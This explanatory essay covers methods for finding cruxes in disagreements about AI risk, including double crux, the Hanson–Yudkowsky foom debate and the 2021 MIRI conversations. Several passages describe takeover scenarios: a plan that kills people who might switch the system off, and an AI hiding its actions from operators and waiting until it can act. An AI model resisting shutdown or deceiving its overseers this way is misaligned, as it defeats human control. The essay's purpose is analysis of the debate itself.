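# Finding the Roots of Disagreement about AI Risk: Double Crux, Dialogues, Adversarial Collaboration and Bets

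## What a crux is and why people in AI strategy look for them

People who have closely studied the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to destroy humanity. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited eleven of them because they were worried (the concerned group) and eleven because they were much less worried (the skeptic group). At the start, the median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% in the skeptic group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

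The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their numbers do not show how opinion divides among experts at large. A tournament the institute ran in 2022 gives a better idea, since it recruited people for their expertise or their forecasting record. The AI experts there put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who are generalists who have proved accurate on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%. Extensive debate brought the two groups hardly any closer, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

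Both groups in the 2023 study also thought it roughly 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outdo human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so their disagreement does not seem to be about whether powerful AI is coming. People can agree on that, argue at length, and still give very different odds on how it will turn out. Most attempts to find out what they disagree about start by looking for a crux.

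### What counts as a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, gives the example of someone who thinks middle school students should wear uniforms and, when pressed, says that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If that is really why she holds the view, good evidence that uniforms don't do this should end her support for them. If she still wants uniforms after seeing the evidence, her crux is something other than the reason she gave.

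People look for cruxes mainly because a crux is usually easier to investigate than the question that depends on it. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, uses school dress codes as an example. It is hard to collect facts on whether schools should have them, because a supporter might have any number of reasons. Once she says she wants them because they reduce distraction, a researcher can study whether dress codes affect how well students concentrate. Sabien also notes that people who argue to win have a motive to hide which reason matters to them. They may list it among ten others that don't matter and let the other side waste time rebutting those.

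Now take an AI case. Suppose Maria wants governments to pause the training of more capable AI systems. Her reason is that she expects dangerous behaviour to stay hidden until a system is too strong for anyone to stop, so that developers would never get any small accidents to learn from. If someone showed her that dangerous behaviour appears early, in weak systems and in plain view, she would drop her support for the pause. Tom opposes the pause because he expects exactly those early warnings, and he would change sides if he learned that they weren't coming. Whether dangerous behaviour shows itself early is then a double crux for Maria and Tom: both rest their view on it, and its answer would move either of them. (CFAR uses the same name for the kind of conversation that looks for one.)

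It need not be a crux for anyone else. A third person might oppose the pause because he thinks no government could enforce it, and news about early warnings would not change his mind. This is why nobody can find people's cruxes just by studying the topic. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page, uses the word a little differently, for the smallest set of questions that would settle all the others. The page describes this way of ordering the disputes but does not attempt it.

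Many beliefs don't rest on a single reason. CFAR notes that someone may have about eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, and suggests saying so and moving on. Evidence also can't settle every crux. The INSEAD working paper *Why They Disagree* analyzes conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Research can test factual premises and often causal ones, but moral disagreements may never be resolved. Disagreements about definitions end once people notice that they mean different things by a term such as "transformative AI".

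### Points of difference and red flags

Two people can disagree sharply about something that is a crux for neither of them. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants how likely the US government was to require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030. The median answer was 80% in the concerned group and 10% in the skeptic group, the widest gap between medians on any question in the set. But each group's median forecast of catastrophe was the same whether or not the government required testing. The two groups could therefore have debated the prospects for such rules at length without changing anyone's forecast of catastrophe.

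Forecasters' views rarely flip from yes to no, so they need a definition of a crux that allows for degrees. In the study's example, an imaginary forecaster called Alice gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast falls to 15.7%. (Weighted by their likelihood, these two forecasts average 20%, as they must if her numbers are consistent.) Learning the answer would move her forecast up or down by about 5.6 percentage points on average, more than a quarter of her original 20%, which makes the question a fairly strong crux for her.

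A red flag is an event that would greatly raise someone's forecast if it happened, however unlikely it is. The skeptics' reaction to "escalating warning shots" shows how a red flag differs from a crux. The term means two separate events before 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. If that happened, the median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median skeptic gave it only a 0.2% chance of happening. If those medians were one person's forecasts, learning whether these events would happen would shift that person's forecast of catastrophe by about 0.005 percentage points on average, or a twentieth of the starting figure.

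Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people discussing AI risk often say "crux" when they mean a red flag in this sense. A government that wants to know when to declare an emergency should collect red flags, but two people who hope to understand each other better by 2030 should look for cruxes, because the red flag will most likely never appear and a skeptic who never expected it to will learn almost nothing from its absence.

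### Why the answer depends on the scenario

AI strategy covers practical questions such as whether to slow or stop AI development, which safety research to fund, and what governments should regulate. People often answer these questions differently because they have different scenarios in mind. A scenario (or threat model) is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. It should cover what the system is like, what it does, and why nobody stops it.

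*List of disagreements in AI safety* covers a wide range of disputes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Its intelligence then explodes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a failure in which people become very good at getting AI to deliver whatever they can measure, but fall behind at measuring what they want. Someone who fears Yudkowsky's scenario will worry about small, unmonitored projects and want a safety method that works the first time. A ban on secret projects would do little against Christiano's scenario, because the trouble builds up through systems that people use openly and are happy with.

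The same proposal can even seem to prevent disaster in one scenario and cause it in another. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning the construction of artificial superintelligence. Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute shares many of his long-term goals but opposes such a pause because he thinks it would raise the chance of a singleton, a single superintelligence with no rival to check it. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, which describes their debate, that is the outcome Miller fears most. More evidence that superintelligence is dangerous wouldn't persuade him to support the pause, since he already believes it is.

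Funding decisions have the same structure. MIRI worked for years on the mathematical theory of agents, while other researchers tried to make existing machine-learning methods safe. Christiano's view, according to the wiki page's guess, is that MIRI's work was fine in principle but there wasn't enough time for it. If so, a funder who agrees with him might change her mind without reading any of the mathematics if she learned that advanced AI was fifty years away.

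Most of these scenarios draw on a few shared ideas, including alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour fit what people want. Participants in the concerned group tended to call it a hard technical problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, whereas many skeptics expected developers to solve it, or at least come close enough.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. A system will do better with more resources and without anyone switching it off, whether its goal is to cure a disease or win at chess. If the claim is true, an AI could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them, so a harmless-sounding goal would be less reassuring than it seems.

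Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast and how smooth that period will be. A slow takeoff would give governments and developers time to notice and correct mistakes, while a takeoff of a few days would leave them with only the precautions they already had.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Takeoff was also the subject of one of the field's earliest long public exchanges, in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks in late 2008 in posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a fast and local jump in capability, which he called "foom". By fast he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), and by local he meant that one AI would far surpass everything around it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson as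 expecting something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades and each improvement giving the others something to build on.

This rested on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether a handful of big insights would be enough to produce general intelligence. If so, one small team could find them and get far ahead of the others. If intelligence instead takes thousands of separate skills and tools, no small project could be good at all of them, and AI developers would have to trade with one another as firms do now. According to the wiki page, the two men's dispute over such sharing stems from this question, and Hanson would side with Yudkowsky if very few insights turned out to be necessary. That looks like a crux for Hanson, and perhaps a double crux, although no experiment available in 2008 could have tested it.

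*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Dai and Crowley, records that the two men continued the debate in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. MIRI's collected edition, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, includes a transcript of the live debate and a later technical report by Yudkowsky. Several of the 2008 posts are about the disagreement itself. Yudkowsky wrote "True Sources of Disagreement", and near the end Hanson wrote "What Core Argument?", a title that suggests the search for the source of their disagreement had not gone well.

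It is also hard to say who won. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's records using predictions they made incidentally about things that might happen before superintelligence. To score the exchange, a reader has to find these predictions in the text and decide what each one meant.

### Four ways of looking

The later formats partly solve that problem, and they require different things of participants. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study, often with a neutral umpire, after agreeing on what evidence would shift each side's view. In these studies, operationalising a claim means turning it into a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer. Bets also have to be operationalised, or the two sides will quarrel over who won.

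| Format | What participants put in | What comes out | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-crux conversation | Their real reasons, including what would change their mind | Ideally, a question on which both views rest | The two people themselves |
| Published dialogue | Arguments and replies, in public | A text or recording of the exchange | Readers, sometimes years later |
| Adversarial collaboration | Probabilities, including "if this happens, then what?" | Estimates of which answers would move whom, and how far | The organisers, and later events |
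| Public bet | Money, and a rule for settling | A winner, a loser and a public record | The bettors or a judge they have agreed on |

The table runs roughly from flexible to strict. In conversation, people can pursue any reason they like, including intuitions they can barely put into words, but outsiders can't tell whether they found anything. A bet gives a clear result but works only for claims that somebody can settle while both parties are around to pay.

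A strict procedure does not guarantee that anyone changes their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether a collaboration of this kind had shifted their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classified as complicated. One of these was that the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. Those scholars could collect data together on the point in dispute. Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will end civilisation, so the participants in the 2023 project had to rely on forecasts about nearer events, nearly all of them due by 2030.

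## Double crux: the procedure and its use on AI questions

CFAR's instructors had been teaching double crux at workshops since at least 2015. In January 2017, one of them, Duncan Sabien, posted a full account of it on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Sabien presented double crux as a rough recipe that several colleagues were still changing.

Double crux treats a disagreement as a difference between two people's beliefs about how the world works. Arguing over their conclusions doesn't help, because the conclusions just follow from those beliefs. According to Sabien, the two people have succeeded once they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts. For example, they might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't.

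CFAR also lists some conditions. Both people must be able to think they might be the one who is wrong. They should assume the other person came to their view honestly, believe the question has a true answer, and be curious about it.

### The steps, applied to a pause

In the earlier example, Maria wants governments to pause the training of more capable AI, and Tom opposes a pause. They begin by stating their disagreement. The method also covers people who differ only in confidence, such as two people who are 60% and 90% sure of the same thing.

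Next they make the disagreement concrete. "Should frontier training be paused?" leaves open who would pause, what they would stop doing and for how long. Maria and Tom might settle on whether the United States and China should impose a three-year ban on any training run larger than the largest one so far. Some disputes end at this step. If Tom had been arguing against a permanent ban, he may not object to a three-year one. Sabien retells a story about a CIA team in the 1950s whose analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report but turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

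Maria and Tom then each write down what would change their mind. They work alone so that neither simply reacts to the other's list. When they compare lists, they look for a question that appears on both and that they answer differently. If that question is still too vague to investigate, they treat it as a new disagreement and repeat these steps.

| Level | Question | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
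| 1 | Should the two countries ban larger training runs for three years? | Yes | No |
| 2 | Will developers notice dangerous behaviour while systems are still weak enough to stop? | No | Yes |
| 3 | If one team trains a hidden harmful aim into a model, will an independent team find it within a month? | Rarely | Usually |

Before they accept a question as a double crux, they have to imagine each answer coming true and check whether their view would change. CFAR calls this step "resonating". Suppose Tom imagines the independent team failing and notices that he would still oppose the ban, because he thinks an aim that somebody hid on purpose may be harder to find than one that arises by accident in training. The question at level 3 is therefore not yet a crux for him.

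They could rewrite it to cover harmful behaviour that arose by accident and that only the first team knows about. They could also add a date and a threshold, such as eight cases found out of ten by the end of 2027. If Tom would now support the ban after a failure, and Maria would stop supporting it after a success, they have a double crux that a research group could test.

When Maria talks to Sam, her crux doesn't affect his view, because he thinks no government could enforce a ban. Sam's crux is whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. That isn't a crux for Maria, who thinks a ban would slow things down even if some firms evaded it. CFAR says it is fine in such a case to concentrate on one person, so they could spend the hour on detection and see whether Sam changes his mind.

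Real arguments about slowing AI down contain many reasons like Sam's. One forum post that collects them includes questions such as whether a superintelligence run by China would be much worse than one run by a democracy, whether an agreement could last thirty years without countries or companies pulling out, and whether AI systems well beyond today's but short of superhuman could do useful safety research. Someone might care a lot about one of these questions and not at all about the others.

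### Lewis's objection

Lewis (2017) argued in *Contra double crux* that pairs like Maria and Tom are the exception. On a difficult topic, a careful person's confidence usually comes from many considerations, some on each side, so losing any one of them changes that confidence only a little. Lewis's examples include the existence of God, the top rate of income tax and whether MIRI does good work. If few people have a crux on such a topic, pairs who share one must be much rarer.

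A question can also be a crux for only one side. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about the quality of MIRI's research. Lewis expected losing it to change his mind substantially, whereas Shulman could lose and still think well of MIRI because of other evidence.

In a follow-up, Lewis proposed a test that anyone can try. Call the main belief B and its supposed crux C. If someone would give up B on learning that C is false, then B can't be true, by that person's lights, unless C is true too. So B can't be more probable than C:

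P(B) ≤ P(C)

Suppose Maria is 90% sure that the ban is right but only 60% sure that the danger would stay hidden. If the hidden danger really is her crux, she should be at most 60% sure that the ban is right. Either she is overconfident or she has other reasons for wanting the ban. If she has several cruxes, all of them necessary, the limit is lower. With three independent cruxes at 80% each, she should be at most about 51% sure.

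Lewis offered to bet that people would break this rule in more than a quarter of cases. But the rule applies only to all-or-nothing cruxes. The 2023 study measured a looser kind of crux, a question that raises or lowers a forecast.

Lewis preferred a method he had seen very good philosophers use, in which each person names the considerations that matter most to them. They rank these by how much each might change someone's mind, discuss them in that order, and move on when a topic stops being productive. They don't have to find a consideration that matters equally to both. Lewis also suspected that double crux gets credit for the attitudes it requires, because two people who are curious, honest and ready to be wrong will probably have a good conversation whichever procedure they follow.

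### What the defenders replied

Defenders mainly reply that looking for a double crux is useful even when people don't find one. Sabien writes that two people who run out of time, or never narrow their dispute to a double crux, will still "understand one another better".

The instructor who had done most of the recent work on the method replied to Lewis and conceded much of the criticism. The instructor agreed that people often fail to find a double crux and often don't need one, because a crux for one side can be enough to make progress. In the instructor's view, most of the benefit came from using parts of the method in ordinary conversation, such as asking oneself what would change one's mind.

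The same instructor made a better argument for cruxes: many separate reasons may depend on an assumption nobody has mentioned. A person can have many grounds for thinking that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, such as textbooks, school experiments and trust in physics. If she learns that she is standing on the Moon, they all become irrelevant. Maria might likewise have six reasons for a pause that all assume powerful AI will arrive within ten years. She could give up any one of them and keep her view, but learning that powerful AI is further away would remove all six. So people can have many reasons, as Lewis observed, and still have a crux underneath them, though it doesn't follow that they usually do.

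CFAR's staff also collected figures at workshops, where they gave pairs about twenty minutes to practise and then asked how it had gone. Of 124 participants, 49% said they had found a double crux. They rated the value of their conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.56 for those who didn't find one. The small difference is what the defenders would predict. But the raters had chosen to attend a workshop and were asked at the end of a class, and people can enjoy a conversation without learning something true in it.

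A stricter count gives a much lower success rate. In the discussion beneath Sabien's handbook chapter, a commenter drawing on the instructors' experience estimated that perhaps a third of beliefs have a single dominant crux. A reader pointed out that both people would then have one in only about a tenth of disagreements, and that the two cruxes would still have to match. The commenter accepted about 5% as the rate for genuine double cruxes, so Lewis seems to have been right that they are rare, even by his opponents' estimate. Another reader asked whether an eager student and an admired teacher might invent a crux between them, and was told this was plausible.

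It is harder to say whether the procedure adds anything to good intentions. Instructors at one workshop taught double crux to half the group and gave the other half general advice on how discussions go wrong. The double-crux half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. However, only that half had been told to turn a dispute into specific predictions, so this step may explain most of the difference. The comparison was informal, and Sabien's chapter acknowledges that nobody had formally studied the method.

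### Sessions on AI strategy

Richard Ngo, who later took part in the 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, held a public double crux with Ben Pace at the Berkeley REACH, a community space in California. They discussed how valuable it is for people to go into AI policy and strategy work, with Ngo optimistic and Pace pessimistic. Ngo reports in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* that they came nowhere near a double crux during the event.

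Ngo and Pace did better after a lot more discussion, when they arrived at some cruxes about where impact comes from in general. Ngo wrote these up with Pace's edits, though Pace regarded the result as a rough summary. Their dispute about AI policy had turned out to depend partly on beliefs that have little to do with AI.

The comments on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* include an example of such a belief. One argument there is that people and companies often succeed without having much impact, because somebody else would have done the same thing. Without Facebook, MySpace would have been the leading social network, and without Newton, Leibniz would still have developed calculus. One reply is that this is less true of companies than of scientific discoveries. A dominant company could have taken any of several forms, and when it has a billion users, which form it takes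 matters a great deal. Someone deciding between a policy career and a startup might well change plans depending on the answer to this question, but no experiment would settle it.

One session can't show how well the method works on AI questions, and outsiders can't examine conversations held in private. *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* observes that the technique had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR, where people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth. When defenders of the technique offered to demonstrate it to doubters one at a time, a critic replied that this would never scale and asked for existing examples that anyone could read.

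A short forum post later called it a waste that nobody had used double crux systematically in the 2021 conversations, and suggested that readers could have come away with a brief, precise account of where the participants disagreed and why. That may be optimistic, since Ngo and Pace needed a long discussion after their event to find even general cruxes. A commenter elsewhere on the forum noted that anyone taking the other side in such an exercise would need to know the subject very well, and wondered whether leading researchers could spare about six months for it.

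### Maps of cruxes

A researcher can also look for cruxes without a conversation, by writing down which questions bear on others. *List of disagreements in AI safety* does this with nested bullet points. For instance, its entry on the probability of doom includes the question of whether small AI failures will come before the end of the world. The format is awkward because one question can matter in several places. For example, the question of what the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across the board) will look like appears under timelines, the probability of doom and MIRI's research.

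A diagram can show this more easily, since one box can have many arrows. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew one for AI alignment. It connects hypotheses to one another and to the research programmes that depend on them. One hypothesis is that advanced AI will behave like an agent with goals, and another is that progress will come in a sudden jump. An arrow means that one hypothesis is evidence for or against another, though not necessarily decisive evidence. The diagram can therefore represent the many weak reasons Lewis had in mind, but it has no numbers to show how weak each one is.

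The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project built a larger model on this diagram. The model runs from general beliefs about intelligence, through the possible routes to human-level AI and the speed of takeoff, to the effects of safety research and the ways people might lose control.

It divides the question of whether takeoff will be fast or slow into four cruxes. One is whether AI that helps improve AI would set off explosive growth in capabilities. Another is whether capabilities would jump at around the human level even without such self-improvement. Someone can say yes to the first and no to the second, so two people who both expect a "fast takeoff" may expect different things.

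The project's software could take probability estimates, but the team mainly published the structure of the arguments and did not forecast how likely a catastrophe is. Without numbers, a reader can see that takeoff speed affects the chance of losing control, but can't tell whether learning how fast takeoff will be would change Maria's forecast by 20 percentage points or by 0.1.

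## The 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

In the published conversations that MIRI hosted in late 2021, researchers looked for the cruxes of their disagreements. Yudkowsky argued mainly with Ngo and then with Christiano, both of whom were more hopeful than he was, in several channels on the chat service Discord. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated the early sessions. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy added comments, as did Shulman and several others. The series ended with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), which revisited the debate with Ngo.

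MIRI describes the transcripts as deliberately raw. The editors fixed typos, moved some messages so that replies followed questions, and removed the names of people who preferred not to appear. Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* presents the logs in chronological order. By LessWrong's count, they total 198,846 words.

Yudkowsky later added a note asking readers not to report any of his arguments as his main one. He explained that what he argues depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. He had come to the first session with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had come with questions. Yudkowsky admitted that his answers sometimes look evasive as a result.

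### Why useful plans might be dangerous

Ngo began by agreeing that people would struggle to align an arbitrarily powerful AI, but he was hopeful because he thought AI would be doing most of the alignment work by then. Yudkowsky replied that he expected only a few groups to have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years after it arrives. After that, he expected too many groups to have it, and one of them to increase its power to a level that destroys the world.

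Yudkowsky therefore thinks somebody has to use an early AGI to stop everyone else, which he calls a pivotal act. His standard example is building microscopic self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. He uses the example to show how powerful the act would have to be, and how far outside normal politics, not to propose doing it. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) starts from the same premise that either AGI destroys the world or someone performs a pivotal act before a careless developer builds AGI.

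Ngo disputed the next step in Yudkowsky's argument, which is that any system capable of a pivotal act must search through possible courses of action and select those that lead to a particular result. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism", in a sense unrelated to the moral theory. A cat does this to a small degree. If the mouse is in a different corner, the cat moves differently but still catches it, so something in the cat must be finding movements that end with a caught mouse.

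Yudkowsky's other illustration is a faulty time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind, but some of its outputs will still kill the people who might switch it off, as instrumental convergence would suggest. He argued that the danger lies in the plans themselves, so a developer can't remove it by building a planner with a milder character. He told Ngo that "the work you're trying to do" is what makes a planner consequentialist.

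Soares compared such a plan to a laser that must refocus in fog and redirect around mirrors to hit a small, distant target. Shutting the AI down is like fog, and changing its goals is like a mirror. Developers want the plan to correct for every disturbance except these two, and Soares thought this was a very unnatural requirement.

Ngo asked about a planner that only writes plans for imaginary situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner would be somewhat safer if it could be built. But he objected that training might not produce a planner that cared only about imaginary cases, and that anyone could describe the real world to it and get a dangerous plan back.

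### Ngo's alternative

Ngo thought that developers might build AI that understands far more than people do but is much worse at pursuing goals in the world. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but became incoherent in long texts. He argued that humans seek power partly because they evolved in a harsh environment, in societies that rewarded power, and with genes that carried so little knowledge that each person had to learn about the world afresh. He thought developers would not need to train an AI scientist under those pressures.

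Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed about more of this than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky accepted that a fairly shallow system might prove a hard mathematical theorem by memorising huge numbers of patterns. He said he would immediately make such a proof the top research priority if it could save the world, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that consisted of proving theorems. Science is riskier because the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, people have to be able to judge its answers, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning.

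Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could keep the ability to do science separate from the ability to take over the world. He thought the two have more in common than people realise, and that a training process which finds one will come close to the other. Similarly, a system that learns to drive red cars very well will be able to drive blue ones, whether or not anyone wanted that.

Ngo replied that such abilities come in degrees. An agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days, he suggested, might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because training had never rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky responded with the example of a language model that was trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (pieces of words) but coped with about 4,000. He also kept asking what anyone would do with an AI so limited, saying that if a rock could save the world, he could build "a very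 safe rock".

During a break, Soares suggested that the crux was whether systems capable of a pivotal act would use their outputs to steer the future unless developers made a serious technical effort to prevent it. Ngo accepted this as a crux for the pivotal act of using AI to do alignment research, and perhaps for a few others. When Yudkowsky had said earlier that AI could not do such research without already being extremely well aligned, Ngo had called this a crux on his side.

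Yudkowsky said that a crux for him was whether people could save the world by doing less dangerous things with an AGI. This was close to Ngo's crux, so they may have had a double crux on the first day, but they didn't pursue it. Ngo said his ideas about pivotal acts were vague and that he would mostly be saying "we can't rule that out", so they agreed to work within Yudkowsky's framing and talk about how minds work instead.

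### Where each thought the other went wrong

Yudkowsky thought Ngo was making a predictable error. In his view, someone who doesn't know what theorem-proving and world domination have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are, and so will be too hopeful about getting one without the other. He compared such people to inventors of perpetual motion machines who, once talked out of one design, come back with a more complicated one whose flaw is harder to see. He believed people making this error needed practice exercises more than arguments, but he hadn't worked out what the exercises should be.

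Ngo pointed out a bias in the other direction, which is that people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears and so would be too ready to assume that anything that can see can also hear. Both biases seem real, so ignorance alone doesn't show whether Ngo was too optimistic or Yudkowsky too pessimistic.

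Ngo's deeper complaint was about what the idea of consequentialism predicts. He began their next session by claiming that Yudkowsky had made related mistakes about consequentialism and self-improving AI. He then questioned him about expected utility theory, the mathematical account of consistent choice, in which an agent scores outcomes and picks the action with the highest average score. Yudkowsky treats the theory as a deep truth about anything that is good at achieving goals, so Ngo asked what new observations it predicts. Yudkowsky thought that it did constrain what people should expect, and that most people couldn't recognise such a deep generalisation because they had never worked with one.

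Yudkowsky's argument rules out finding, by anything like current methods, a system that makes superb plans for almost any purpose but would need a great deal of further work to make dangerous ones. Nobody could check this in 2021, because no system could yet plan that well for so many purposes. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* returned to the question of when AI systems show consequentialism at all.

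### Gradual or abrupt takeoff

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about AI takeoff, starting from an essay Christiano wrote in 2018. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. One version of this view is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky was willing to argue that this won't happen. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

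According to MIRI's summary, Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether developers already had the essential technology for AGI. Christiano thought they had it in systems such as GPT-3 and needed to keep scaling it up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that its arrival would probably take people by surprise.

In the log where Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss the essay, Yudkowsky attacks the inference that an earlier system with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80% slower. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, their reactor was almost ready but still not running. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but haven't travelled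 a tenth of the distance to the Moon.

He also gave an AI version. A system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave well and wait, but one that can hide everything may act. A small improvement in ability could therefore cause an enormous change in behaviour.

In the log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that innovations start small and have big effects only after they have grown into industries. The Wright brothers' aeroplane changed very little until other people had spent years improving it. He expected AI to resemble computers, cars, trains and solar panels, and asked for examples other than nuclear weapons that fitted Yudkowsky's picture. Even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to build, in a country that already spent more on munitions than any other.

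Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano were using the first aeroplane flight to stand for different things. Yudkowsky compares it to the arrival of AGI, which hasn't happened yet, while Christiano compares it to early successes of modern AI such as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. On Christiano's view, people are now living through the decades of investment that follow the first flight. More facts about aviation wouldn't help them decide which comparison is right.

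The difference between chimpanzees and humans was harder for Christiano's side to explain, because a modest change in brains did lead to a huge change in power. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo argued that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for developing technology, since they had no culture in which discoveries could accumulate. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, he argued, so later systems won't gain suddenly from acquiring it. Yudkowsky thought the human case was still relevant because a few genetic changes had produced a mind that could handle many new problems at once, and AI developers might come across something similar.

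Shulman accepted that AI that speeds up AI research can produce very fast growth at the end, but he doubted that there would also be a sudden leap in algorithms just as AI begins to improve itself. He thought such a leap would be "a 'separate, additional miracle'", which the fast growth doesn't require.

### Go, Atari and what each view forbids

Yudkowsky and Christiano made some progress when they discussed Go. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and Yudkowsky regarded this as a clear break in the trend. Christiano looked up the record and found that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015. He first estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later and stronger system, was about five or six years ahead of that trend.

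Christiano then redid the calculation using Elo ratings, which chess players also use. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and the earlier trend was about 200 points a year, so DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead. Christiano lowered this to roughly ten years to account for better hardware and a bias in how DeepMind had measured the gap.

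Christiano doubled his estimate in Yudkowsky's favour, but this made little difference to the argument because he had always said that a game with little investment behind it could see a jump. He thought they probably still disagreed deeply about what the case meant. Chess was no better as a test, because Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion about what the trend should look like, though he guessed that progress had jumped with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, and again with DeepMind's programs.

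In November Yudkowsky raised a new example, a system called EfficientZero that had learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. He wrote that if the result was as good as it looked, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Shah pointed out that its scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much more practice the older systems would need to match it, and one outside estimate was about four times as much.

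Christiano and Yudkowsky then spent two days discussing whether that counted as a surprise. Christiano guessed that researchers had made gains of about 4x, 2x and 4x in successive years, so another 4x gain was unsurprising. Few people were working on the problem. The previous record belonged to a small academic group, whose method EfficientZero had largely combined with one of DeepMind's. If DeepMind had tried hard at the same task and failed, Christiano would have given a new team of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

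This led Christiano to his clearest statement of what his view rules out. Yudkowsky asked whether the view depended on AGI coming out of a crowded, well-funded line of research, and Christiano agreed that something like that was essential. He would see it as a serious challenge if a clever insight led to a big commercial application in a field that few people were working on. For example, he would be truly surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work. He wouldn't necessarily be surprised if a team of ten outperformed Google Translate, but said he would have to look up the economics first.

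Yudkowsky's view ruled out the slow doubling of the world economy before the end of the world. He also mostly expected the period of roughly human-level AGI to last less than five years. He said his model of intelligence ruled out very little else. He thought it quite possible that the world would end before anyone sold self-driving cars on the mass market, but he also thought the cars might come first.

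### The search for a bet

Christiano was willing to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. They began with world output, because it was the measure in Christiano's essay, but both expected it to stay on trend for some years. A slow doubling of output would eventually prove Yudkowsky wrong, but if he was right about how AI development would end, he would not be alive to collect.

Christiano then proposed that they agree about past technologies before betting on future ones, which led to the argument about aeroplanes and atomic bombs. Yudkowsky had been discussing bridges and ships only because the other side seemed to care about them, and he didn't think they had anything to do with AGI. When he said he expected AI to be unlike earlier technologies, Christiano accepted this as an answer but wished it came with some "before-end-of-days prediction".

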